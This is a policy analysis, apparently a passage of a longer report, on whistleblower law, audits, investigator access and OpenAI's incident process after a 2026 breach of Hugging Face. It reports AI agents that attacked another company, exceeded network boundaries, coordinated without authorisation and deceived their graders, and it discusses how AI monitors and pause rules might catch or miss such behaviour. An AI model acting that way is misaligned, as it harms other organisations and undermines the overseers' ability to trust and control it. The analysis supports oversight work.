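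The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. Staff must be told about their rights, either through a permanent notice or in writing every year. AIWI found no explicit commitment in OpenAI's policy to the monthly updates, quarterly reports or annual notice, although OpenAI may do all of these in practice. AIWI also noted that OpenAI seems to let all employees use its anonymous channel, which is more than the law requires.

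The monthly update makes it harder for a company to ignore someone who reports a concern, because that person will at least learn if nothing is happening. The quarterly report to directors is less useful because a company can release a model between reports. OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it released the model on 3 September. If an evaluator had raised a separate concern between those dates, the directors might not have read about it until after the release.

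SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These duties apply whether or not an employee speaks up. But the company writes the summaries, so if a team lead has already softened a finding, the state will receive the softened version. It is also doubtful that the Hugging Face breach counted as a critical safety incident, since most of the definitions require death or injury.

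From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised yearly figures on the reports received from covered employees. These may be the first public numbers on how often AI staff go to a regulator, though they won't include concerns that stayed inside a company.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's law. Amendments brought the act close to California's law, so it should also cover models used only inside a company.

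The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues note that most other states protect only people who report a violation of the law. An evaluator in New York may therefore be better protected than one in most other states.

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to provide an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for such reports in November 2025, before the protection began.

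The European rules protect a wide range of people, but they cover reports of legal breaches, and a dangerous capability is not a breach. An evaluator could report that a company hid a result from its legally required risk assessment, but might have no breach to report if the company had not yet understood the result. The AI Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the market. The Next Web pointed out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research prototype that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

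US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues described all three as proposals in August 2026. By the end of September, binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress, where Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

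| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | In force | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for serious AI risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | 1 January 2026 | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody specifically, but general labour law applies | Under labour law, a substantial and specific danger | 1 January 2027 | Probably covered |
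| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and many others | Breaches of EU law | 2 August 2026 | Mostly not covered |
| Grassley's federal bill | AI employees, plus contractors in the defence-bill version | A substantial and specific danger, or a breach of law | Not passed as of August 2026 | Probably covered |

Grassley's bill would suit an evaluator better than SB 53, because a danger would not have to threaten a fixed number of deaths to be covered. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether present law would protect an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned the government. One of the three, Karl Koch, leads AIWI and has campaigned for laws like Grassley's, but whether that employee was protected would be clearer under the bill than under existing law.

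A federal law could also remove whistleblower protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. If the final text overrode SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower rules, evaluators in California would lose the anonymous channel and monthly updates that the state now guarantees.

These laws mainly affect people who have recognised a danger and are afraid to report it. Retaliation can be difficult to prove even when a law prohibits it. Sayidali and colleagues mention a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. OpenAI gave a different reason, which she denies. SB 53 helps in such cases by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing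 evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### Safety teams and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

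The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company could choose an auditor and agree on a narrow contract before anyone has settled what a proper audit includes. Such a contract might leave out the raw transcripts, which an auditor needs to spot a summary that understates the findings. The timing may not matter if the auditors spend the first weeks learning how each company works.

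A new internal safety team will add little at a company that already has safety staff, as OpenAI did throughout May and June 2026. The team would help more if the accord gave it the right to see every test result or delay a release, but Reuters mentioned neither right.

Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and that audits should be mandatory and independent. A company would find it harder to end a mandatory audit after an embarrassing report. But on the government software projects that Keil and colleagues studied, staff resented the auditors and told them as little as possible, so a legal mandate alone would not get auditors the truth.

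Anthropic has promised two outside checks. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Outside experts must also review a Risk Report in full if it covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. These experts must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly unredacted report and may publish criticisms that reveal nothing confidential. Because they rely on what Anthropic has written, they are better able to question its reasoning than to discover a result that the report's writers were never told about.

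### The terms on which METR and Redwood entered OpenAI

One example of outside access is the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for which two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. Wijk and colleagues had seven questions to answer about which models took part, what those models did and why, but none about what OpenAI's staff had seen or done. The agreed period began on 26 June, a day before the port-sweep alert, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later.

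The investigators' planned two days at OpenAI's offices grew to six because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms, but the investigators could say publicly if a redaction removed something important. They reported one such redaction, about how the prototype was trained and used, and stated that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

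METR had published its own ideas about such investigations shortly before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them, and the investigators got only part of what METR had asked for:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
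| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and could edit the result. They also argued that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for future invitations have a reason to be lenient. The investigators do depend on OpenAI in this way, but the published report does not look especially lenient. It describes agents attacking another company and deceiving their graders, and it lists its own limitations at length. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the prototype either, because it had cut off access to the model after the breach. The investigators praised OpenAI for letting them in so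 early and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The choice of questions limited what the public learned about reporting more than any limits on access to the models did. Even full access would not have explained why nothing came of the sighting in May. METR's proposal to interview staff could help, but most of its suggested questions are about the models' motives and training. A future agreement could add questions about who first saw the behaviour, whom they told, what they wrote, and who decided to continue. OpenAI was conducting its own review with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee could ask those questions without waiting for METR.

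### OpenAI's new incident process

In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI described changes that rely less on employees choosing to speak up. AI monitors check agents' written reasoning and actions for behavior such as deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to extend them to all work in which a model can use tools. When a monitor finds something concerning, the system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes.

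At OpenAI, the most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. Under the new targets, teams should pause the activity after about one hour.

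The rule now puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a run. It would also have changed the decision on 27 June, provided OpenAI classed that alert as severe. The on-call staff traced the alert to real agents moving through the network, so they could not have called it false and would have had to pause the run.

OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, how serious each one is, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart an activity. Its examples include attempts to get around boundaries, such as the internet access that a team saw in May, and unauthorised coordination between agents, which on-call staff came across in June. Written rules could help staff recognise problems they should report, because they can compare what they see with a list.

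Much of this was still unfinished in August. OpenAI wrote that it was "developing" the severity levels and would "clarify" who decides. The monitors are AI models and may miss problems or rate other agents' behavior too leniently. The alerts go to security and research staff, who can stop an experiment but do not decide whether to release a model. OpenAI did not specify when an executive or the board must be told about an alert.

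The process covers misbehaviour, but a dangerous capability finding may not involve any. If a model gives excellent answers in a test about making a biological weapon, it has done what it was asked to do, so no monitor for misbehaviour would alert anyone. The evaluator still has to decide whether to report the result.

### What automatic reporting would cost

None of the published policies or laws described here clearly requires raw test results to go to decision-makers automatically. OpenAI's alerts come closest, but they notify responders of misbehaviour rather than sending test scores to executives. Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's Capabilities Reports do reach decision-makers, but only after someone writes them.

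A company could require its testing software to send any score that crosses a fixed threshold straight to a panel such as the Safety Advisory Group. The software would include the number of attempts, the hours spent on elicitation and a link to the transcripts. The evaluator would no longer have to weigh the benefit of reporting against annoying the team, and no team lead could tone down the result before it reached the panel.

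Such a rule would produce false alarms, and how many depends on where the company draws the line. Suppose it produces 480 test results a year, of which 12 deserve an executive's attention:

| Results sent automatically | Worrying results sent | Harmless results sent | Share that are worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only scores above the threshold | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Also scores just below it, or far above the previous model's | 11 | 47 | 19% |
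| Every result | 12 | 468 | 2.5% |

These numbers are invented, but the middle rule looks like a good compromise. It catches nearly twice as many worrying results as the strict rule, and it sends the panel 58 results a year, or a little over one a week. If each takes an hour to review, that is a modest amount of work for a company about to release a model that could help someone make a weapon. Sending the panel every result would catch only one more worrying one, and the panel would probably stop reading them.

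The delay depends on whether a result only goes to the panel or also stops work. If each of the 58 results halted a project for two days, the company would lose 116 project-days a year. If the company released 12 models a year and the panel spent two days before each release reviewing all of that model's results together, it would lose 24 project-days. A company could send the panel many results and reserve automatic pauses for cases where waiting for the pre-release review would be dangerous, such as an agent breaking out of its test.

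Such pauses are harder to keep from disrupting research because companies run so many agents. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 agent runs a week, of which 10 are out of bounds. It catches 9 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, which makes about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alerts are false. If responders fail to clear a fifth of the false alarms within 30 minutes, they pause about 20 harmless experiments a week. Researchers would soon complain, and responders might start dismissing alerts too quickly. OpenAI pages staff around the clock only for the most severe alerts, which should reduce the problem, but it has not published how many of those alerts are false.

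People could also get around an automatic rule, as state agencies do when they split up projects to stay below the limit for an outside review. A team might try a test informally first and run the official version only once it knew the score would be low, so the software should log trial runs too. The software would also pass on a misleadingly low score from a rushed test, so the panel needs to see the hours spent on elicitation next to the score.

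The panel would also have to record its response to each result. A score that is sent automatically is as easy to ignore as any other warning, and perhaps easier, because no colleague is waiting for a reply.
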